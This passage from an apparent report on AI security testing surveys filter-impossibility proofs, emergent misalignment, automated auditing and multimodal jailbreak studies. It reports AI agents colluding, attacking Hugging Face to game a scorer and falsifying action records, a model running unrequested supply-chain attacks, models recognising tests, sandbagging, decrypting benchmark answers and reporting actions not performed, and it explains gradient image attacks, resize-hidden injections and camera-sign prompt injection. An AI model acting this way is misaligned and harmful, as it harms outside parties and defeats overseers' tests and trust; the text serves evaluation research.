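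*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices used to write an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

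A related theorem covers filters that read the model's answer, even if they run for longer than the model does. It assumes that neither the filter nor the model can directly consult the standard that defines harm. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

The theorems show that such models exist, not that ordinary training produces one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but compare it to a flaw in Ethereum contracts that also seemed artificial until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. A developer could also use a filter as powerful as the model. They reply that this raises the questions of how to make the filter itself safe and why not use it in place of the model. They conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has. The theorems rule out an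 external filter that works perfectly for every model, but a filter that stops most attacks on a particular model remains possible.

### Proofs about the surrounding software

Another response is to prove properties of the ordinary software around the model. Engineers have done this for demanding systems. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), a meeting programme, mentions a project by the US defence research agency DARPA that created provably secure software for military vehicles.

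For example, an email agent might be required never to send a private file to anyone outside the company. The software attaches a "private" label to the file and to everything computed from it, including any text the model writes after reading it. All outgoing mail passes through one function, which refuses to send labelled content to an outside address. A programmer can prove from the code that no other route to the network exists and that the software never loses a label. The guarantee then holds whatever the model does, even if a prompt injection has taken it over.

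The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses this idea. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and web pages but can't use any tools. The software records where each piece of data came from and checks permissions before every action. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted injections, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

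The guarantee covers only what the written permissions forbid, so if they allow payments to any supplier, an injection can still choose the wrong one. Strict labels also block legitimate work, since an agent that has read one private file may no longer be allowed to answer a customer. The proof assumes that the underlying code works correctly, so a memory error like the one in vLLM's image decoder could let an attacker bypass the checks. This approach helps least with a chatbot that has no tools, because its only action is to show text to its user, and a rule restricting that text would again have to define a harmful answer.

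## Behaviour that nobody specified or foresaw

Tests and proofs start from a property that someone has written down. Large models also do things that nobody thought to write down, which was the fifth premise of the argument against testing the core. Behaviour is emergent if the developers didn't specify it and nobody could readily have predicted it from smaller models or from the aims of the training. Learning French from French web pages isn't emergent, because everyone expects a model to do it even though no developer specifies it. The second condition depends on what people know, so a behaviour can stop being emergent once testers have seen it and learned to expect it.

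Researchers use the word for four different things, and each breaks a different assumption of security testing.

| What happens | The assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| An ability appears abruptly in a larger model | Tests of the last version show roughly what the next one can do |
| Training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere | After a change, it is enough to retest the part that changed |
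| Many agents together do what none would do alone | Tests of one copy show how a thousand copies will behave |
| A model recognises a test | The system behaves the same way in the test as in use |

### Abilities that appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero regardless of how much computation was used to train them, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion.

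Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They traced the jumps to how researchers had scored the answers. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so a model can improve for a long time before its score moves. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was gradual. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

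Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation but thought it incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple choice is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit for rating the right option more highly until it ranks first.

A gradual improvement can look like a jump. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the attack with probability p²⁰, which rises steeply as p approaches 1.

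| Model version | Success on one step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 70% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 90% | 12% |
| 5 | 98% | 67% |

A tester who tries version 3 fifty times has a 56% chance of seeing no successes. Two versions later, the model succeeds in two out of three tries.

Schaeffer and colleagues would be right that success on the individual steps did not change abruptly, but the tester may still be surprised. The damage comes from completed attacks, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for security. Tracking individual steps would have given some warning, but only if someone had already thought of this attack and divided it into steps. Small errors in the per-step forecast also multiply across the attack. A tester who expected version 5 to reach 95% per step would have predicted 36% for the whole attack.

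The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, but late that year GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The goal was to obtain one administrator's password hash, so the result doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came.

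The prediction concerned a harder test than the one the models took. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the differences between the range and a real network. AISI had switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons, no security team was watching, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first.

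### Broad changes after narrow training

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers had selected the eight questions, so the 20% isn't an estimate for ordinary conversation. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

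The controls show that flawed code alone doesn't cause the effect. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a security class. The difference was whether the assistant in the examples was deceiving the user.

A conventional regression test could easily miss this. A tester of a model fine-tuned to write code would check its code and perhaps rerun the jailbreak tests. But Betley and colleagues' model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model that they had trained to comply with them. Their model would have done fairly well on a refusal benchmark while giving unsolicited hostile advice elsewhere. In another version, the researchers tied the effect to a backdoor trigger, and the misaligned answers almost disappeared without it.

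Later work has partly explained the cause. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, so it requires neither training on code nor a very large model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to examine GPT-4o's internal activations. One feature that grew stronger during training on the bad examples was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Strengthening a general character that the model had already learned from its data was probably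 the easiest way for training to fit the bad examples.

The researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed with it, which is better evidence of a cause than most findings from sparse autoencoders provide. A developer could measure the feature after every round of training and investigate if it rises, without guessing which questions would bring the behaviour out. However, this test needs access to the weights, and a different kind of misalignment might not involve this feature. In these experiments, a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

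### Agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a target program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets and had no part in the test.

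Errors in the benchmark made many of these agents' tasks impossible. METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass without solving the task. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

OpenAI's test plan scored each agent on its own task. But METR found that together the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but gave the others information. A tester could have run one isolated agent a thousand times without seeing any of this. Among 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Testers who compute confidence intervals from repeated runs assume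 that one run doesn't influence another, which was badly wrong here.

The test environment contributed to the failure. Its broken tasks gave agents a reason to look for a way round the scorer, its isolation had a gap, and the agents could reach the internet. The environment also became harder to trust as a source of evidence, because about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions. All the cases METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones.

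METR's account also has limits. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information. METR did not examine whether the incident was part of a pattern, but The Decoder reports that METR has separately documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

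### The unrequested supply-chain attack

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install. AISI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulated environment that included a simulated internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack, which nobody had asked for, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

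Unclear instructions explain only some of this. AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. Sometimes it took the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

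AISI could write this test partly because similar incidents had already happened. During a routine comparison of two simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs, it had discovered agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI says information from earlier incidents helped it assess Astra's behaviour. A plan written before those incidents might well have left this test out.

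The choice of tests can reverse a comparison between models. OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI found the opposite. Both results may be correct, because a model can improve on average but get worse in one situation. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

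AISI considers the simulation the main limitation of its result. The model may have noticed that the environment was artificial and behaved differently because of it. In that case, its attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network.

### When a model recognises the test

Ordinary software can behave differently under test if a programmer writes it to do so. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained code that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A large model can also come to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to.

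In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They showed the models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They scored the answers by ROC-AUC, the measure TrojAI used for its backdoor detectors, on which guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest model scored highest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had measured scores of up to 0.83 on a different collection, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

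These figures are probably upper estimates, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. They also depend on where the real transcripts come from. Li and colleagues found that all the judges rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use than those by other models. The choice of model accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores, although which model wrote a transcript has nothing to do with whether the conversation was a test.

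A second method is to count how often a model mentions being tested, unprompted, in its written reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research saw this in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own environments. The rate varies with the test as well as the model, so the lower recent figures don't show that recognition is declining. These rates are also lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

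Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for signs that it recognises it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* cites such signs in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

The gap between tests and real conversations is what damages the inference from one to the other. If a model recognises a share r of tests and misbehaves with probability g when it recognises one and h when it doesn't, the testers measure

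measured rate = r · g + (1 − r) · h.

In use, the model almost never suspects a test, so the true rate of the behaviour is close to h, the rate when it suspects nothing. Suppose h is 5%, the rate when it does suspect a test (g) is zero, and it suspects a test in 80% of trials (r). The testers then measure 1%, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

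Testers could correct for recognition, much as they correct for a judge's errors, if they knew r, the share of tests the model recognises, and g, the rate of the behaviour in those tests. But r is uncertain. When g is zero, a measured rate of 1% implies a true rate of 1.1% if the model recognises 9% of tests and 5% if it recognises 80%. The rate g can also be higher than the true rate. For example, a model may attack a simulated network because it has recognised that nobody will come to harm, so the test exaggerates the danger. Recognition can also inflate a measured ability. While working on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was in, then found and decrypted the answers.

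Training against bad behaviour can make the problem worse. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced models' covert misbehaviour in tests but also made them more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

Hiding a test from a capable agent is hard. AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and took some measures to conceal the agent's location. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Testers with white-box access can instead suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

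### Eliciting abilities before release

Elicitation means trying to find the most a model can do, so that testers discover new abilities before release. The tester picks a dangerous ability and a task that measures it, then obtains a version of the model without refusals or filters, since these could hide the ability. The tester gives the model suitable tools, tries different prompts, and raises its token budget until the score stops improving. Some testers also fine-tune the model on a few worked solutions.

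According to AISI, raising the usual token caps changes how capable a model appears, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field seems to be moving. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 50 million would have turned at least half of its 12 successes into failures. Even the uncapped result is a lower bound, since AISI expects that better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve it.

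A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI ran an exercise in which one team trained some models to sandbag and another tried ten ways to detect it. The second team could not reliably tell those models from honest ones. Further training on correct solutions usually brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

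Elicitation works only for abilities that the testers have thought of. It can show that a model is able to attack a network when instructed to. But AISI's result for Astra was about an attack without any instruction, which a test of ability doesn't measure.

### Forecasting from smaller models

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, testers should be able to predict many abilities in advance. They would measure smaller models on a score that gives partial credit, fit a curve to the results, extend it to the size of the planned model, and convert the predicted score into a success rate for the whole task. In the 20-step example, the single-step results of versions 1 to 3 would have been enough to predict that version 4 would succeed at each step 90% of the time, and so complete the whole attack 12% of the time.

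OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) similarly describes an accurate prediction of the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a coding test, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The report also gives a counterexample. Earlier models had got worse as they grew on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

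A forecast therefore needs a task, a score that changes gradually and a trend that continues. Related methods predict how often a failure will occur over many more queries, but somebody must first define the failure. None of these methods would have predicted emergent misalignment, because nobody was measuring how hostile models became after training on flawed code.

### Automated auditing with Petri and Bloom

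Automated auditing aims to find failures without people having to write every test beforehand. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses one model to investigate another. A person writes a seed instruction, for example to test whether the model under test, called the target, will conceal a mistake from its manager. An auditor model invents a suitable scenario, writes the system prompt and the user's messages, and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the transcripts with the worst scores.

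Multi-turn testing can expose harm that builds up over a conversation, which a fixed list of single questions would miss. For example, a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026 describes a user who presents a romance scam, bit by bit, as helping a widowed relative to find a financially secure partner. Business Standard reports that the company recommends letting a model play the user and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

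Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. The audits found deception and cooperation with misuse. They also found a behaviour that few testers would have listed in advance, in which models reported supposed wrongdoing to outsiders when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Petri 2.0, from 2026, has 181 seed instructions and a filter that rejects unrealistic moves by the auditor.

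Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, examines one behaviour at a time in more depth, and *ANCHOR* (2026) describes it as complementary to Petri. The user describes a behaviour, such as sabotage. One model works out what would count as an example, later steps generate and run many different scenarios, and a judge estimates how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic tested Bloom on ten models that it had deliberately given odd habits, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the normal model. A manual check found that the normal model also had the tenth model's habit. Bloom's frequency estimates are more useful than Petri's, but it can only test for behaviours that somebody has already thought to describe.

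The model being tested, called the target, often recognises that it is in an audit. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, cite one study in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits, and another in which models rated Petri audits as less realistic than real transcripts 95% of the time. To make audits more realistic, they had the auditor draft several versions of each move, and a copy of the target criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic one. They then showed the target a finished audit beside a real conversation and asked which looked more real. A target that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. The new method raised the share of comparisons in which the target picked the audit from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and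 from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, so even the improved audits were usually easy to recognise.

The more realistic audits also found different faults. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the original audits largely because it took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, but it rarely did this in the realistic scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests in the original audits, but went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work. Opus 4.8 reported actions it hadn't performed more often in the realistic audits. A developer using only the original audits would have worried about the wrong behaviour in all three models. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used the same amount of computation to run more attempts instead of making the audits more realistic, they found more bad behaviour, but in less realistic conversations.

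*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the context an auditor receives can change how often it elicits a behaviour, so two teams with the same target and seeds may report different rates. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reduces how much the auditor has to invent by starting from a real, harmless coding session and having the target continue from there. The auditor still has to make up the rest.

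*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release as a research priority. Petri is an early version of this, but its seeds still direct the search. According to AISI, detecting failures that no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question. A standard Petri audit also has a single target, so it could not have shown hundreds of agents joining one another's attack. To test for that, an auditor would need many targets that can communicate and a judge that can follow all of them. METR struggled to follow all the agents even after the event, when it had the messages and about $400,000 worth of computation.

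## Attacks through images, sound and mixed inputs

Petri and Bloom test a model mainly through text, but one premise of the argument against testing the core is that every added input type gives attackers more routes. Several studies have compared these routes, and in some of them plain text attacks worked better than image attacks.

### Why an image is more than another text field

An attacker who has the weights can improve an image gradually. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, an open-source framework for red teaming multimodal models, write the attacker's aim as a formula. For an image, it amounts to finding the altered picture v′ that minimises

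−log p(y | v′, t), subject to |v′ᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Here v is the original picture, t is the text sent with it, y is the harmful answer the attacker wants, and ε is the largest change allowed. The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether a slight increase or decrease would make y more probable. The attacker adjusts all the values at once and repeats. Text can't be changed in such small steps, so in attacks on text the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement to try.

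Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because an image has so many colour values. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1, and changing any one of them by 1 changes the score of the token an attacker wants by 0.01. If the attacker shifts all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by one grey level, each in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the token's odds by more than 350. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.015. Real networks aren't this simple, but the example shows why a fuzzer that adds random noise to images can miss a weakness that a gradient attack finds easily.

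Safety training may also be less thorough for images and sound, since developers have far more examples of harmful requests in text. A model that refuses a typed request may comply when the same words appear in a photograph.

An attacker can also split a request between input types. For example, a user might photograph two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed, and ask whether combining them would clean better. The photograph and the question are each harmless alone, so a filter that checks them separately will pass both. Only checking them together can reveal the danger. This user may be innocent and need a warning, but an attacker can exploit the same gap by moving the incriminating part of a request into the picture.

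The model often doesn't receive the picture the user sent. Suppose the software shrinks an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 500 by 500 using the simplest method, keeping one pixel in every 64. An attacker who controls those pixels, 1.6% of the total, controls what the model receives, while a person looking at the full image sees something else. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated such attacks on several Google products in 2025. In one demonstration, instructions that became legible only after resizing led a command-line tool to send a user's calendar data to an outsider. A tester who inspects only the original file would not see the instructions.

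### Whether an image made for one model works on another

Two papers from 2023 showed that gradient attacks on images can defeat safety training. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues first tested automatic text attacks on problems where brute-force search had already found a successful attack. The text attacks of the time often failed to find one, so a failed attack was poor evidence that a model was safe. Image attacks, however, easily made several open models produce harmful text. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues optimised a single image to make a model more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences. The same image also made the model comply with a wide range of other harmful requests.

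Most outsiders don't have the weights of a commercial model, so they would have to optimise an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. The images worked on the models they were optimised on, including groups of eight at once, but rarely on any other, even one with the same vision component or language model. Images transferred partially only between near-identical models, such as two checkpoints from one training run. A developer that publishes the weights of one model and sells access to a close relative should therefore test whether these images transfer between the two.

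Text jailbreaks do often transfer between models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this is because text jailbreaks consist of words, which every model takes as input. In their explanation, an optimised image works through the internal numbers that one particular model converts it into, and other models arrange these numbers differently.

Attacks with other goals transfer more easily. Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that images optimised on open models could make GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini misidentify their content, for example by labelling a hazardous object as safe. This attack doesn't have to overcome a refusal, but it could defeat a system that uses the model to moderate pictures. An attacker can also avoid the transfer problem by using pictures whose content a person can understand. An image generator can draw a new picture after each refusal, so the attacker needs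 only the target's answers.

### What four studies counted as success

Published success rates for attacks with images range from almost 0% to almost 100%, partly because researchers count different things. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025), people wrote the attacks and rated the answers. Wang and colleagues used OpenRT to run automated attacks on 20 models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested text and image inputs separately. In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one language model combined elementary strategies from a list of 30, while other models wrote the text and drew the picture.

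| Study | What counts as a success | Judge | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | A rating of "mildly harmful" or worse | People | One answer per prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | A score of 5 out of 5 | GPT-4o-mini | Depends on the attack |
| Ma and colleagues, text attacks | An answer not classed as safe | Qwen3Guard | 30 attacks per request |
| Zhao and colleagues | A score of at least 4 out of 5 | GPT-4.1 | Up to 10 |

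Ford and colleagues describe their success rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but their figures match the share of individual ratings at "mildly harmful" or above. If three of ten raters find a response mildly harmful, it therefore counts as three successes and seven failures.

The measured failure rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the threshold. In Ma and colleagues' text tests, 45.7% of GPT-5.2's answers were not safe, but at least one of the 30 attacks succeeded on 94% of the requests, according to the attacks' own judges. The lower figure describes an average attack, while the higher one applies to an attacker who can try all 30.

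### The same prompts on two generations of models

In a study by Ford and colleagues, 26 red teamers wrote 363 prompts with an image and 363 matching prompts in text alone. The prompts concerned illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Four models produced 2,904 answers, which 17 people rated on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written them. Text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often overall (35%) than prompts with images (31%). The team later gave the same prompts to four newer models, and 12 people rated the 2,904 new answers.

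| Earlier and newer model | Earlier, with image | Earlier, text only | Newer, with image | Newer, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 8% | 30% | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 61% | 64% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 45% | 32% | 35% | 33% |

Across both kinds of prompt, the attack success rate rose from 19% for the earlier GPT model to 27% for the newer one, and from about 11% to 19% for the Claude models. The rates rose even though the newer models had an advantage, because the red teamers could revise a prompt after an earlier model refused it but nobody adjusted the prompts to the newer models.

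But most of the rise came from answers that raters called mildly harmful. If only answers rated "moderately harmful" or worse count as successes, the rate falls from 15.2% for GPT-4o to 12.7% for GPT-5, though it still rises for Claude, from 5.7% to 8.2%. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful, and the two phases had different numbers of raters, so part of the change may come from differences in rating. The study supports the claim that the gap between images and text changes from one model generation to the next more strongly than the claim that GPT-5 is more dangerous than GPT-4o.

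The researchers attribute Claude's low scores to frequent refusals rather than safer answers, but their published counts don't fit this well. Flat refusals made up 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o but 13% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and they fell to under 1% for GPT-5 and about 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Raters may have counted only generic replies such as "I can't help with that" as refusals, and treated longer refusals that engaged with the request as harmless answers. The study had no separate category for these longer refusals, so its results don't establish how Claude avoided harm.

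The prompts also tested a limited kind of image attack. Of the 363 prompts with an image, 211 paired a harmless image with harmful text, and only 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text. The red teamers worked by hand, so the results provide little evidence about images optimised by gradient.

### Automated attacks with text and images

Attacks succeeded 49.14% of the time on average across the 20 models in OpenRT. Individual model averages ranged from 13.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, although the abstract presents 49.14% as a maximum among leading models. Ten of the models were tested with images as well as text, and their published results cover 26 text attacks and nine image attacks. The text attacks had a higher average success rate than the image attacks on eight of these ten models.

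| Model | Average for text attacks | Average for image attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.2% | 30.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.4% | 19.2% |

The comparison favours text attacks, because seven of them used a longer conversation or several cooperating models, while every image attack used a single turn. Without those seven, the text average for Gemini 3 Pro drops to 27.0%, below the image average. For GPT-5.2 it drops to 23.4%, still above the image average.

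Average success rates can hide a serious weakness, as the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show. Ten of the 26 text attacks never worked on it, and most of the others rarely did. But an image attack called MML, which relies on encryption across text and image, succeeded 75% of the time, more than any other attack tested on that model. On GPT-5.2 it succeeded only 4.5% of the time. A tester who used only text attacks, or who chose image attacks by how well they worked on GPT-5.2, would probably have missed this weakness.

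Ma and colleagues also found that models resisted image attacks better than text attacks. Under attack, 54.3% of GPT-5.2's answers were safe in the text tests and 97.2% in the image tests. Gemini 3 Pro's figures were 41.2% and 75.4%, and the other three models tested on both also scored higher with images. Because text and images had separate tests, the gap may come from weaker image attacks as well as from stronger safeguards. The 97.2% figure may also overstate GPT-5.2's resistance, since one of Wang and colleagues' image attacks succeeded against it 65% of the time.

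Zhao and colleagues report the highest success rates. Their method succeeded on 95.5% of requests, averaged over five models, and on 97.7% with GPT-5, and it needed fewer than two queries per request on average. An older image attack, which writes the harmful request into a picture, succeeded on 83.1% of requests with the open model LLaVA-1.6 but only 5.7% with GPT-5. Developers seem to have dealt with that older attack, but not with new combinations.

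Zhao and colleagues measured what each input type contributed, using GPT-5 and 50 requests about illegal activities. Plain requests succeeded 8% of the time, image strategies alone 24%, text strategies alone 94%, and both together 100%. The image-only attacks were at a disadvantage because their accompanying text still contained the original harmful request, which GPT-5's outer filter could easily catch. The improvement from 94% to 100% is only three requests. Choosing strategies at random worked 94% of the time, so most of the attack's strength came from combining strategies rather than from selecting them carefully. A tester could probably find many of the same failures by sampling combinations, without building a planner.

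### Sound, video and robots

Sound, like images, is continuous, so attackers can optimise it by gradient. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that barely audible changes to almost any recording could make a speech recogniser transcribe it as a phrase of their choice. In *SpeechGuard* (2024), Peri and colleagues applied gradient attacks to language models that accept speech. The attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on the model they were optimised for and about 10% of the time on others. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar gap for images.

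Simpler attacks can also work. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024), Yang and colleagues asked open audio models harmful questions in speech and succeeded 69% of the time on average. They also found that irrelevant background noise could weaken a model's safeguards against typed questions. The Best-of-N attack, which resamples a request thousands of times, extends to speech by varying features such as speed, pitch and background noise. These results are about two years old, so the success rates may not apply to current models.

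Video adds order and timing. A model that samples one frame per second from a 30-frame-per-second video misses 29 of every 30 frames. A person watching at normal speed may overlook an instruction that appears in a single sampled frame, or notice one that the model never receives. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark of 2,264 pairs of videos and questions, includes questions that look harmless but become harmful in combination with the video. Attacks using these questions with their videos succeeded 67% of the time on average across 24 models.

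When a model controls a machine, a wrong answer can become a physical action. In 2024, Robey and colleagues used an automated text attack on three robot systems, including a commercial robot dog, and often got harmful actions for every request they tried. Burbano and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can carry out prompt injection through a camera, without access to the text input. They placed signs with written commands in view of models that guide drones and vehicles, and the models followed the commands, both in simulation and on a small robotic car.

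Software can check the outcome of such a test, for example whether the vehicle entered a forbidden area. But a sign that works in one photograph may fail at another distance or in different light, so the tester has to repeat the trial under varied conditions, preferably in simulation first.

### Whether extra inputs make a model less secure

In the two studies that ran many automated attacks on current commercial models, text attacks usually worked better than image attacks, so images are not always the easier way in. This may be because researchers have worked on text attacks for longer, or because a model understands a typed request more reliably than one hidden in a picture.

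Image attacks can add to the risk even when they succeed less often than text attacks. Suppose text attacks succeed on 40 of 200 requests and image attacks on 30, including 20 on which text attacks also succeed. An attacker who can use both succeeds on 50, so adding images raises the success rate from 20% to 25%. If text attacks already succeed on 94% of requests, as they did on GPT-5.2 in Ma and colleagues' tests, images can add at most six percentage points. Images matter more for a model with strong text safeguards, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

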